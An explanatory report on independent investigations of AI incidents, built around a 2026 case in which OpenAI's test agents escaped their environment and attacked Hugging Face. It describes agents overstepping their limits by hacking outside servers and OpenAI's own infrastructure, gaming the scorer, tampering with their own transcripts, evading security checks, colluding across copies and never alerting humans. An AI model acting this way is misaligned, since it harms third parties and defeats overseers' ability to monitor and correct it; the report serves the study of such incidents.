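# Independent investigation of incidents at AI companies: scope, access and credibility

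## What is an independent investigation of an AI incident, and who carries one out?

In an independent investigation of an AI incident, people who do not work for the company that made an AI system study why it caused harm or broke out of limits its makers had set. The practice is new. The best-known case began in July 2026, when AI systems that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the attack. At the end of the month it let in three outside researchers, two from the nonprofit METR and one from the research group Redwood Research, to study why the models had behaved as they did. The researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits, and METR published their findings on 26 August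 as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI chose these investigators, agreed on the questions with them, gave them the records and kept a right to remove information from what they published. It is hard to decide how much to believe findings made under these conditions, and doing so requires defining a few terms first.

In this field, a developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps, for instance by running commands on a computer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent that had remote access to a user's machine and changed the system until the computer no longer worked. An agent also includes scaffolding, the ordinary software that passes text to the model and carries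 out the commands it writes, and a fault in the scaffolding can cause an accident too.

A transcript records one agent's run: its instructions, its actions, what the tools returned and, where the developer includes it, the agent's reasoning. METR's investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, most of them many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and had AI agents do most of the reading. The reasoning in a transcript is a chain of thought, text that the model writes before it acts or answers, and is the closest thing investigators have to a statement of motive. In one OpenAI test that Ezell and colleagues cite, an agent's chain of thought contained a plan to cheat by skipping unit tests, which are small automatic checks of whether code works.

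Official definitions of "incident" require harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to any of these a "hazard". People who work on AI safety mostly use "incident" for both. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) applied the word to another OpenAI case from the same week, in which a model awaiting release had escaped its sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. The wider sense suits investigators better, since an escape that harms nobody can have the same cause as one that harms someone.

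Propensity means what a model tends to do in a given situation, rather than what it is able to do. A researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, defines it in *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs* as "what models will try to do". If a model can break into a server when a tester asks it to, it has that capability. Whether it also breaks into a server that nobody mentioned, because doing so might raise its test score, is a matter of propensity. OpenAI was running its test to measure capability and got unplanned evidence about propensity.

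### Testing, auditing, post-mortems and investigations of behaviour

Outsiders examine AI developers in at least four ways, which are easy to confuse because the same organisations do several of them. METR's list of 2026 publications includes pre-release tests of models, reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, three-week attempts to defeat the internal monitoring at Anthropic and at OpenAI, and the Hugging Face work. This confusion is not new. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Alignment Forum, quotes METR's description of its early work as "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures", done without formal arrangements or commitments on access.

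Testers who examine a model before release try to establish what it can do and how dangerous that is. They need the model itself, enough computing allowance to run it many times and, for dangerous skills, a version without the filters that block risky requests. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026. Developers took part in twelve, and the other three cover Chinese models, from DeepSeek and the Qwen family, which anyone can download and run. A test like this supports a conclusion about one model under the conditions of the test. It doesn't cover models that never come up for release, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI describes as an internal research prototype that it never intended to publish.

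*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of an AI company as rigorous third-party verification of its safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. That information can include model internals, training processes, compute allocation, governance records and staff interviews. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, has founded a nonprofit, AVERI, to promote such audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

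The conclusions an audit can reach depend on how much the auditor has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest, which they regard as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells it and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. An audit need not explain any particular event, although they want serious incidents to trigger a new review.

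A security post-mortem covers how an intruder got in, what it reached and how to close the hole. The people who write one need server logs, records of who used which passwords and keys, and access to the damaged systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is an example, and OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike, among other advisers, to validate its key findings. In that incident, AI agents escaped their test environment through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, the software that fetched code packages for them. Warning signs are also part of a post-mortem. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

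An investigation of model behaviour asks why the model did what it did. A post-mortem of a human intrusion can leave the motive to the police, but an AI agent's motive is an engineering problem, because the developer's own training may have produced it and may produce it again in the next model. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, another Alignment Forum post, calls this work "model forensics" and gives the main argument for it, which is that a harmful act alone does not show that a model's goals conflict with its developer's. The model may have acted for a benign reason, and researchers found one in most published cases where they investigated further.

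When an AI agent sends a user's private data to a stranger, the network activity looks like theft, but the cause may be hidden instructions on a web page, an attack known as prompt injection. Ezell and colleagues divide the possible causes into system factors (training, scaffolding, standing instructions), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information the agent came across) and cognitive errors (what the agent overlooked or misjudged). The cognitive error is the most immediate cause of the harm, and the other factors come earlier. In this example, the developer could screen incoming text better or keep the agent away from untrusted sites. To identify the causes, investigators need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and details of the tools. Public databases of AI incidents mostly lack this information because they rely on voluntary reports and leave out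 sensitive material such as chains of thought.

Two accounts of the Hugging Face break-in agree on how it happened but differ on why. OpenAI's first account described the models as bent on stealing the solutions to ExploitGym, the cybersecurity benchmark they were taking. METR's investigators read the agents' reasoning and concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. A developer trying to prevent another break-in might well draw different lessons from the two accounts, such as to guard the answer key or to stop setting tasks that agents can pass only by cheating.

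The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises METR's July proposal for a thorough inquiry of this kind. Under the proposal, investigators should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. Ideally there would also be ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. All this could take weeks or months. At OpenAI the investigators had transcripts, a copy of the agents' messages to one another and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the "highly-persistent internal model", or HPIM, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack; OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model. So they could describe the reasoning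 on record, but could not check whether HPIM would do the same again under slightly different conditions.

### The organisations

| Organisation | Legal form | Funding | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | US nonprofit | Donations and a small European AI Office contract; no money from AI companies, but free use of their models | Tests models, reviews developers' risk reports, investigates incidents |
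| Redwood Research | US nonprofit | Donations and grants | Studies how to keep untrustworthy models under control; one of its staff joined the METR team at OpenAI |
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of the British government | Public money | Tests models and researches their risks |
| SecureBio | US nonprofit | Mainly philanthropic grants | Tests whether models could help someone to cause biological harm |
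| CrowdStrike | US company listed on the stock market | Clients' fees | Reconstructs intrusions; checked OpenAI's account of what the agents did in its own and Hugging Face's networks |
| Irregular | Private company | Venture capital and clients' fees | Builds the simulated environments in which developers test models' hacking skills |

METR matters most for what follows. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, started it in 2022 as a project of the Alignment Research Center, and it later became a separate organisation. Business Standard reports that it has around 35 staff and recent funding commitments of about $71 million over six months. Barnes has said that the shortage is of researchers, not money. So few people are qualified for this work that the rows of the table overlap. METR names the UK AI Security Institute as a donor, and Ryan Greenblatt, who went into OpenAI on Redwood's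 behalf, now appears on METR's staff list.

### What "independent" means

Being a separate legal entity does little to make an investigator independent. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually grant inside access through one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Independence can be broken into five questions: who chooses the investigator, who sets the scope, who supplies the evidence, who controls publication and who pays. An investigator may be independent in some of these respects but not others. A financial auditor, for example, is paid by the company whose books it checks, but law and professional standards fix much of what it must examine.

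OpenAI chose METR and Redwood to investigate the incident, but it could have chosen not to bring in anyone. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien judge in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably fell below the reporting thresholds of state laws in California, Illinois and New York, which left the public dependent on voluntary disclosure. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams complained that, as far as they knew, the only people to look into the incident "did so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". A developer that is free to choose its investigators can favour those it expects to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to limit companies' ability to shop around for a friendly auditor.

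Scope means the dates, systems and questions that an investigation may cover. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI requested. An investigator can answer every question in scope correctly and still leave readers with a false impression if the worst events happened outside the dates or systems covered.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They requested data from OpenAI, which first supplied about 285 transcripts it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and on the last visit supplied a much broader set of 1,196. Evidence that the developer does not hold is valuable here because investigators can check the developer's data against it. Hugging Face had its own records, and its date for the end of the attack, 13 July, agrees with what METR found in the transcripts.

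A developer may have the right to redact information from a report, or the stronger right to veto its publication. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, except the broad scope and terms of the engagement. As a safeguard, METR begins the report with a redaction summary statement, where it discloses whether the developer removed anything important to the conclusions without agreeing to a description of what is missing.

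METR is least open to criticism over money. It took no payment from OpenAI, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. AVERI follows a similar policy. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), it accepts free model access but no cash from the leading developers, and it took no compensation for an audit of Google DeepMind. Donations may not cover regular audits of every large developer, and Brundage has raised two other ways to pay for them: a fund that the whole industry pays into, and a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select".

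## How was the attack on Hugging Face investigated, and what was found?

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who worked under contract to METR. They agreed on terms with OpenAI on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the attack, and began work on its premises that evening. They had planned to stay two days, until the evening of 31 July, but OpenAI invited them back for 5–6 August and again for 15–16 August. Most of METR's published analysis rests on material they received during the last visit.

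The agreement set seven questions:

1. Which models took part, did OpenAI use them internally or only test them, and were any of them never meant for release?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were the key actions, in order?
4. What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did the agents take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did separate copies of the models collaborate to any significant extent, and how?
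7. Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute to the behaviour?

METR adapted six of these from its July proposal, and OpenAI asked for the one about ExploitGym. Everything else was out of scope, including how training had produced the behaviour.

### The three visits

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but some discovered they could leave notes for one another in Artifactory, the package software they all used. Most of the evidence comes from this improvised message board and the transcripts of the agents that used it. On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts of its own choosing and a partial reconstruction of the board, with about 150,000 entries. The investigators asked for more and got about 200 more transcripts and a full copy of the board, with 1.2 million entries, which reached them late on the final day. They also interviewed about eight researchers. They wrote in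 the draft they submitted on 1 August that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how OpenAI had assembled the data or how much was missing.

On 3 August they proposed a wider set of records that would let them check whether they had seen all the relevant activity, but said they would go ahead without it if the report described the gap. OpenAI preferred that they go ahead without it, because assembling everything would take much longer.

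The investigators' 285 transcripts turned out to be missing most of the attack. On their second visit, the investigators found a way to match messages to the agents that wrote them, and tried it on 100 messages picked at random. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the author of only three of these among their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity, so a report published in early August would have been based on less than a third of it. OpenAI sent its estimate on 12 August and invited the investigators to come back and study a fuller set.

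For the third visit, OpenAI selected transcripts with a simple search for ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address. The search found 1,074 runs of HPIM and 122 of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had already released to the public. These runs made up most of the final set. The investigators repeated their test on another 100 messages and found the exact action that had written 93 of them, and a likely author for six more. METR concludes that the agents in this set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. The transcripts record a little over 90% of the board's activity because many are missing short stretches.

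The fuller records also changed the findings. After the second visit, the investigators still did not know how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. They thought PHASEONE, a word that kept appearing on the board, was a stage in a project. On the third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually the one that organised much of the work. They could now put the agents' large projects in chronological order. They also discovered that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier search had missed.

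The 1.2 million entries contain far fewer than 1.2 million messages, because agents could post only short texts and so cut files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. METR identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages, and thinks that a few thousand more remain among the entries it could not classify. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. They checked 20 of these estimates against exact times from OpenAI and found them accurate to within a few minutes, though METR warns that some others may be off by hours.

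They also needed OpenAI's help with tools. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, but the filters that stop the public version from assisting hackers interfered at first. OpenAI turned the filters off for them and raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Hugging Face had faced the same obstacle during the attack. According to Fortune (2026), it first tried to respond with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work, and then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Outsiders using an ordinary customer account to read the same transcripts would probably have learned much less from them in six days.

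### Models, instructions and impossible tasks

In late July the public did not know which models had taken part. OpenAI's first statement named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and its president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune that these were two of "a combination of different models". METR found only HPIM and GPT-5.6 Sol, with the latter accounting for about 5% of the agents in the attack, but METR cannot rule out a small contribution from other models. OpenAI says that HPIM is about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, that a small number of staff used it for research, and that it was trained, among other things, to be persistent and to work with other agents.

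As far as METR could tell, HPIM was not designed to comply with every request or to misbehave so that researchers could study it, as some models are. This makes the incident harder to dismiss as the result of a deliberately unsafe model. However, OpenAI had turned off GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking filters for the test, and HPIM ran without OpenAI's usual production safeguards.

The agents' instructions described ordinary ExploitGym tasks. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves success. The instructions warned that the agent would fail if it used any other method. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. But on the message board they received requests and assignments from other agents, which they may have treated as instructions. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught the models to collaborate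 with other agents in some settings, which could explain why they complied.

Many of the tasks had no solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. They did not intend this, but it is often hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is usable. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). This share may be lower than the creators' estimate because OpenAI's scorer accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's summary for general readers, reports that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

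According to METR, an agent that cannot succeed honestly keeps looking for a way to cheat. Because the tasks concern flaws in real software, it often tries to download another version of the program or find instructions online, which leads it to Artifactory and so to the other agents. Some agents also had budgets large enough to run for days.

That 93% is strong evidence that impossible tasks drove the behaviour, but they can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If it spread the tasks evenly, at least 4,000 of them had a task from the unsolved set, but only about 1,200 agents used the board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when they were allowed to reason for longer.

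### From a request for help to an attack

On 26 June, before the test that led to the attack, agents in an earlier ExploitGym run gained administrator access to Artifactory. Their heavy traffic made it stop working on 4 July. OpenAI installed a fresh copy on 6 July and allowed testing to resume the next day. The reinstallation erased the messages that agents had left in Artifactory.

At about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed that other agents were using the same copy of Artifactory, so it left them a message asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent wrote in its chain of thought, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

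The agents soon learned how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. Submitting these flags would have earned them full marks, but the agents had read the published ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained without solving the task. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. For days, hundreds of agents tried to evade the check they expected, and OpenAI notes that none of this improved their scores.

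On the morning of 9 July, PHASEONE10841 handed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent divided the work among others. METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and that the recipients often passed on parts of their work. The agents tried several ways of fooling the scorer at once: replacing the target programs with easier ones, tampering with the records of their runs, and interfering with the scoring itself.

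The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, or information about the scorer. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face login credentials on the open internet and shared them. METR mentions two credentials and OpenAI counts 14. OpenAI examined the intrusion itself more closely, so its count is probably more accurate. Early on 11 July the same agent got a Hugging Face server to return private data. Within hours, the share of agents on the board working on Hugging Face rose from about 20% to over 90%. That afternoon another agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

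Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR does not know why, but it suspects that an outside process ended the runs, because none of the agents had mentioned a common deadline. Activity on the board fell sharply, and on 13 July Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

The number of messages fell during this period, which METR describes as the attack winding down, but the damage slowed much less. According to OpenAI's chronology, agents gathered more passwords and keys from Hugging Face's systems through the afternoon of 12 July. Fewer agents were at work by just after midnight on 13 July, but they had deeper access and downloaded private source code.

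### How the agents worked together

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

The agents also developed rules. They set up mailboxes, claimed ownership of shared equipment and used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop one another from acting. On 13 July one agent posted under another's name by mistake and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, and by the end of the day 19 of them had published keys and signed 429 messages. The rules didn't always work. In one case an agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came.

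The investigators seem to have been most surprised by how often agents put their own task at risk for the others. The scorer runs only after an agent has finished, so no agent could watch its own scoring, but it could arrange for information to reach the board afterwards. Trying this might make the agent fail its task, and brought it no benefit. "Recruiters" looked for agents close to the end of their budgets and pressed them to volunteer. An agent planning a similarly risky experiment got permission on condition that it accepted "permadeath". Another hesitated to give up its very large remaining budget, but agreed after reasoning that its own prospects were poor anyway.

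METR believes that the agents achieved things by cooperating that no single agent could have, and this is clearly right for observing the scorer. How much the cooperation helped overall is less certain. Agents built confident theories about why their computers kept restarting, but most of the predictions failed. METR notes that the board may have distracted agents as well as helped them. By 13 July the agents had not found the general method of cheating they were looking for.

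### Motives

To find out why agents joined the attack, the investigators had an AI agent examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It judged that 97 of them were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or in other agents' records, while 66 wanted shared equipment or credentials in general and 21 wanted to help the others. Asked to name one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

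These figures alone are weak support for METR's conclusion that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer rather than steal answers. Nearly all the agents expressed both interests, and the investigators did not have time to check the classification carefully and concede the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The agents' situation is better evidence. They could already produce the flags, and many had decided that their task had no legitimate solution, so an answer key would have helped them little. They lacked a way to make a flag look honestly earned. Even so, many had no definite plan. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers had reasoned that old records might contain something new and could help the wider group.

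OpenAI still wrote in its technical report of 26 August that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". In the summary it published the same day, it was closer to METR's view than it had been in July. It wrote that in many cases agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct flag because of their reasoning about the supposed scorer.

Agents often recognised that they were doing something outside their task. The investigators checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this, and in those they found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the assignment. One agent called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the board for permission to email a researcher whose private data it wanted. A third agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). The agent that had asked accepted the veto,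 even though it was working from a computer that agents had broken into. Such objections seldom had much effect. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope and continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

No agent alerted a human. The investigators searched all of the agents' transcripts for attempts to do so and found three to six agents that briefly considered it. Some wrote that reporting was not their task. Others wrote that they had no way to contact anyone, though they did not look for one. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority. An AI model read the transcripts, so the search could have missed an attempt, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests there was one. OpenAI learned what was happening from an automated security alert on 19 July.

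The agents tried to conceal their actions, mostly from automated systems. They aimed to mislead the scorer, and they often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks at both companies. At least 20% of them showed a clear interest in altering their own transcripts, and METR found at least 96 transcripts with successful alterations, all apparently small tests. Attempts to deceive people were rare. In the clearest cases, agents gave harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious changes submitted to Hugging Face. OpenAI's researchers told the investigators they had the same impression.

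### OpenAI's own inquiry

OpenAI started its own inquiry before METR arrived. After the alert on 19 July, its security staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had disclosed an attack by an unknown intruder on 16 July and had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same account on that service and the address of OpenAI's copy of Artifactory. By 20 July, OpenAI had concluded that its agents were probably the intruder.

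Staff from across the company then worked on the case and reported to senior executives. Outside lawyers took part, and CrowdStrike was among the experts engaged to assist them. OpenAI said in its announcement that its Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, would oversee the review.

OpenAI could search its own servers and training records, so its technical report covers what the outsiders could not examine. OpenAI reported that agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. It traced the first message on an improvised message board to 12 May, when an agent in a training run asked for a missing file. An internal team noticed such messages in late May, but the leaders who handled the Artifactory failure in July did not understand their importance. After 13 July the agents attacked OpenAI's own network,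 and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a research cluster.

OpenAI also looked for the origins of the behaviour in training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later. In one of the training runs that contributed to HPIM, OpenAI found that agents probed forbidden parts of their surroundings more often as training went on, and that serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also became more common. These findings are the most direct evidence so far on what caused the incident, and they come only from OpenAI.

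Some of OpenAI's other conclusions are reassuring but need more caution. The company reports that, in experiments it calls preliminary, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when given the instructions and software that customers' agents use. It also reports that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. However, it had refined its monitors using what it learned from this incident before making that claim, so they were likely to detect it.

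### What the outsiders added

The two reports appeared on the same day, OpenAI's at 37 pages and METR's at 91 (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had first disclosed the message board on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference, on the day the investigators' second visit began. The board's size was still news when the reports appeared, because OpenAI's technical report contains no totals for the agents that used the board, the messages they exchanged or the agents that joined the attack.

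METR also published the breakdown of motives, a detailed history of how the agents organised themselves, and the finding that none of them tried to warn anyone. The two reports are hard to reconcile on tampering. OpenAI writes that no tampering attempt it observed had affected the logs its scorers and monitors see, whereas METR found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI supplied.

The reports agree on most other points, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two teams had worked independently. OpenAI acknowledges that the outside investigators' assessment informed its own analysis. METR relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for technical details of the intrusion, did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to confirm its contents. METR's contribution is most independent where its investigators did their own counts, as they did for the agents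 and messages on the board.

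## What did the scope set by OpenAI leave out?

On 28 July 2026, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a list of questions that investigators should answer after an AI agent seriously misbehaves. It wanted developers to log such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. The seven questions it then agreed with OpenAI cover about half of that list. They address the agents' actions and reasoning during the attack on Hugging Face, but not where the behaviour came from, how common it is or whether OpenAI's remedies will work.

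### METR's list

The Decoder sorts METR's questions for investigators into two groups. The first covers the misbehaviour itself: which models took part, under what conditions, which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning changed, whether it actively deceived people, whether copies of the model colluded, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second covers causes: whether particular runs of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) strengthened the behaviour, whether the behaviour appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would deal with the cause.

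Each answer has a practical use. A developer that knows which models misbehaved, and under what conditions, can check other models it trained or tested in the same way. The agents' reasoning matters because a misunderstanding and a deliberate break-in can leave the same traces. Evidence of deception would cast doubt on the developer's other records of its agents, and evidence of collusion would mean that monitoring agents individually is not enough. An incident shows only how far agents went on one occasion, and they may have been willing to behave worse.

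The questions about causes matter for prevention. A developer that traces the behaviour to the training run can change that run. Tests of earlier versions might have caught the behaviour if it grew slowly, but would have given little warning if it appeared suddenly. Closing the route that agents took may not make them less inclined to look for another.

| METR's proposal of 28 July | Agreement of 29 July |
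|---|---|
| Which models took part? | Included |
| Under what conditions and instructions? | Included |
| What did the agents do, and in what order? | Included |
| How did their reasoning change? | Included |
| Did they actively deceive people? | Included, reworded as whether they took steps to conceal their actions |
| Did separate copies of the models collude? | Included |
| Which safeguards were active? | Only in part: how well safeguards worked was out of scope |
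| Was the behaviour part of a pattern of similar incidents? | Left out |
| Would the agents have done worse in other circumstances? | Left out |
| How did the behaviour arise in training? | Left out |
| Would the developer's countermeasures work? | Left out |
| (Not in the proposal) | Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute? Added at OpenAI's request |

METR and OpenAI also agreed to leave out everything else, including how far the intruders got and how well OpenAI investigated itself. METR describes how agents took over a rented machine belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base for the attack, but the scope did not cover whether they used the message board to hack anyone besides Hugging Face. The investigators also did not look into whether HPIM, the unreleased model behind most of the attack, might have indirectly influenced OpenAI's public products, for example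 by producing training data for them. They did not assess whether GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking filters would have stopped the attack, though METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

On 29 July, OpenAI described the outside work as an assessment of "model behavior observed during the incident" and said CrowdStrike was helping it check what the models had done in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks. This division of labour explains why METR did not measure the extent of the break-in, but not why training was excluded, since knowing where a behaviour came from is a large part of understanding it.

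### The dates

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) wrongly gives it as 7 to 13 July, although virtually all the transcripts METR reviewed date from 7 July or later. OpenAI told METR that it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory, the package software, on that day, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. Hugging Face's records support the end date, but METR could not confirm that no model had gained this access before 26 June, because checking that was also out of scope.

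These limits are sensible for a history of the attack on Hugging Face, but less so for a study of why agents do such things, because similar behaviour had begun at least seven weeks before the period opens. OpenAI writes in its technical report that on 8 May an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible, because it depended on online documents the agent could not reach. The agent tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch them. On 13 May another agent, searching for a missing file, used a Hugging Face access token (a kind of password) that someone had exposed on the internet. On 26 May agents got onto the internet through Artifactory. Others got there by a different route, found six exposed tokens, used them to create a repository on Hugging Face, and set up a relay for web traffic there.

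By the end of May, agents at OpenAI had faced impossible tasks, misused Artifactory, left notes for one another and used strangers' Hugging Face credentials. The July attack combined all of these. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the activity of 26 May is connected to the July intrusion. But if the two are unconnected, the May events would be better evidence of propensity, because agents in unrelated runs that keep finding the same methods can't simply be copying one another.

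METR saw very little from the early part of the official period either. Its only transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory, was one from 26 June that it had requested. In that transcript, the agent that OpenAI believes was first to gain administrator access finds a message board already in use. METR saw none of the board's messages from the next ten days and relied on OpenAI's assurance that it was missing no critical steps. OpenAI told METR that the switch had erased the old messages, but it writes in its technical report that it preserved the old installation's storage when it took the software offline on 5 July. If the messages survive there, someone could still compare the earlier board with the later one and see how much of July's organisation was new.

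The end date excludes more alarming events. According to Axios, agents broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. On 19 July they used a recently disclosed flaw to take control of a Linux machine beneath their test environment, and then gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. The same day, in a separate test, another internal model found signing keys that earlier agents had left behind and created a new administrator credential. This model came from the same family as Astra, the flagship that OpenAI was rolling out by early September. METR had identified only HPIM and GPT-5.6 Sol in the attack on Hugging Face. That may well be right for the attack, but a reader could easily conclude that they are the only OpenAI models that behave this way, when at least one other does.

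The best available evidence on whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances comes from the same week. With more time and more access, agents broke into the company that was testing them and reached credentials for the system meant to detect intruders. METR did not have the transcripts, where the agents' reasoning might show whether they wanted those credentials to avoid detection or just collected every password they came across.

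Experiments could have helped with this question too. OpenAI had shut off access to HPIM, but the investigators had a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its hacking filters. With more time, they could have run it in copies of the test with, for example, a more sensitive simulated target. The results would have been weak evidence about HPIM, but still a useful first step.

The gap matters for interpreting the incident. Cotra (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, in her personal view, the incident is more than halfway to a full takeover by AI. She thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of agents running inside an AI company. Whether they would try depends on their propensity to do so, and her investigation excluded the experiments and the week of activity that bear most directly on that question.

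The end date excluded little of the activity on the message board itself. METR identified 5,855 files on the board, of which agents posted 5,161 between 7 and 13 July. It also identified 37,597 messages that shared information or ideas, of which agents posted 37,386 in that period. METR noticed that a later group of agents rediscovered the board after 13 July and learned from the old messages how to sign their own cryptographically. It did not follow this up, which is worrying because the later agents were learning from a group that was no longer active.

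The end date also weakens one finding about the period before it. METR found no agent that had managed to edit its old records, but it cannot rule out that agents did so after 13 July, when they controlled more of OpenAI's systems.

### The cause

METR's report describes much of the situation that led the agents to attack. Many had impossible tasks, believed that a strict scorer would catch them if they cheated, and found one another through a shared piece of software. But the investigators could not study why HPIM responded by breaking into another company instead of reporting that the task was impossible.

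HPIM agents outnumbered GPT-5.6 Sol agents in the attack by about nineteen to one, but the two models were equally likely to join in if OpenAI launched them in the same proportion. Comparing the models would require knowing how many agents OpenAI launched for each, and what tasks and budgets those agents received.

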